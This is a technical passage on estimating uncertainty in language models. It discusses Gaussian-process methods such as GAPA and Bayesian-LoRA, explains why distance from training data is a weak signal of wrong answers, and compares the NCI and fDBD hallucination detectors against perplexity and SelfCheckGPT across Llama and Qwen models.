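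The closest test of a Gaussian process at this size puts it inside the network instead of at the output. Bergna and colleagues added GAPA to Llama-3.2-3B, which has about three billion parameters. For reference data, they collected about 12 million vectors that a chosen layer produced on Wikipedia articles and compressed them into cluster centres. They tested whether GAPA could distinguish new Wikipedia passages from general web text. At each position, GAPA drew 512 sets of logits for the 512 most likely tokens, and the score was the average disagreement between the resulting predictions.

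Once GAPA had about 1,000 or more cluster centres, it did better than the entropy of the model's own predictions. The entropy had an unfair advantage, because it was computed after dividing all the logits by the number that gave the highest possible AUROC on the test data. GAPA generally worked best in later layers. A Laplace approximation of the output layer did no better than chance.

GAPA therefore picked up differences that no rescaling of the logits could reveal. But Bergna and colleagues note that the web text was probably familiar to Llama itself, and unfamiliar only relative to the stored Wikipedia vectors. A high score in this test means that a passage is unlike Wikipedia, which doesn't imply that the model lacks knowledge about its subject.

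*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) uses Gaussian processes in another way. LoRA fine-tunes a model efficiently by keeping the original weights fixed and adding a small correction, the product of two thin matrices. *Bayesian-LoRA* puts a Gaussian process prior on these matrices and samples several versions of the correction. The spread of the resulting predictions measures epistemic uncertainty, but this reflects uncertainty about the weights rather than an input's distance from the training features. Each sample also requires another pass through the network.

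### False answers from familiar features

Distance from the training data may be a weak indicator of whether a language model's answer is true, which is often what matters most. Suppose someone asks where a little-known writer was born. The training text contains many sentences about writers' birthplaces, so the features for this question can lie in a dense region even if the model never learned this fact. The model may then name a plausible but wrong city. A popular misconception is even harder to detect from distance, because the false answer itself may be common in the training text. Conversely, a model can correctly add two long numbers that never appeared together in the training text.

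A perfect novelty detector can therefore be a poor error detector. Suppose a model gets 20 of 80 familiar questions wrong and 10 of 20 unfamiliar ones, so it is wrong twice as often on the unfamiliar questions. A detector that gives all the familiar questions one score and all the unfamiliar ones a higher score separates the two groups perfectly. But its AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones is only 0.60, counting ties as half.

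Feature density is also hard to estimate for a language model. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that developers often keep the training text private, and that calculating statistics over all of it would take too much computation anyway. A small sample could be biased because the text is so diverse.

They therefore adapted two image-classification detectors that need only the mean of the training features, and replaced that mean with the point where the logits of all tokens are as close to equal as possible. Llama-3.2-3B's output layer has no constant terms, so this point is the origin, where every logit is zero. On a set of commonsense questions, one of the detectors had an AUROC of 0.661 with this substitute and 0.628 with a mean estimated from the questions' training set.

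That detector is NCI, the neural collapse score of Liu and Qin. As adapted here, it measures how closely the features align with the weight vector of the most likely token, multiplied by that vector's length. When the mean is the origin, this equals the largest logit divided by the length of the feature vector. The other detector, fDBD, estimates how far the features would have to move for another token to become the most likely. It divides this distance by the features' distance from the mean and averages the result over the alternative tokens.

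Neither NCI nor fDBD measures distance from the training data. Suppose two tokens have weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the features are (3, 1). The logits are 3 and 1, so NCI is 3/√10, or 0.95. The distance to the decision boundary is 2/√2 = 1.41, so fDBD is 1.41/√10, or 0.45. If the features double to (6, 2), softmax confidence rises from 0.88 to 0.98, but both scores stay the same, so they indicate neither more confidence nor more uncertainty farther from the origin.

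The test counted every incorrect answer as a hallucination. The models reasoned step by step through commonsense questions (CSQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and AQuA), and each score was an average over all the tokens in the response. One baseline was perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens it produced. Another was SelfCheckGPT, which generates several answers and checks whether they contradict each other. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers:

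| Model | Task | Perplexity | SelfCheckGPT | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | CSQA | 0.632 | 0.642 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 0.696 | 0.743 | 0.763 | 0.756 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AQuA | 0.729 | 0.660 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | CSQA | 0.619 | 0.602 | 0.716 | 0.715 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.772 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AQuA | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.782 | 0.771 |
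| Qwen-3-32B | CSQA | 0.584 | not tested | 0.645 | 0.657 |
| Qwen-3-32B | GSM8K | 0.769 | not tested | 0.758 | 0.806 |
| Qwen-3-32B | AQuA | 0.539 | not tested | 0.603 | 0.654 |

fDBD beat perplexity in all nine comparisons, and NCI did so in eight. Both add less than one millisecond per token to a generation time of about 32 milliseconds, while SelfCheckGPT needs several complete answers. The differences on AQuA are uncertain because the test has only 254 questions. If half the answers are wrong, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03.

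These results show that a detector built for unfamiliar images can help find wrong answers from models with up to 32 billion parameters. They aren't evidence of distance awareness, because the scores measure how clearly the model favors one token over the others. With an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81, the detector also misses many confident errors.

The scores kept some of their advantage on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With Llama-3.2-3B, NCI had an AUROC of 0.682 and fDBD 0.678, compared with 0.638 for perplexity. The advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where an answer often has only a few tokens, so there is little to average. A model that has learned a false fact may also give the wrong token the highest probability at every step.
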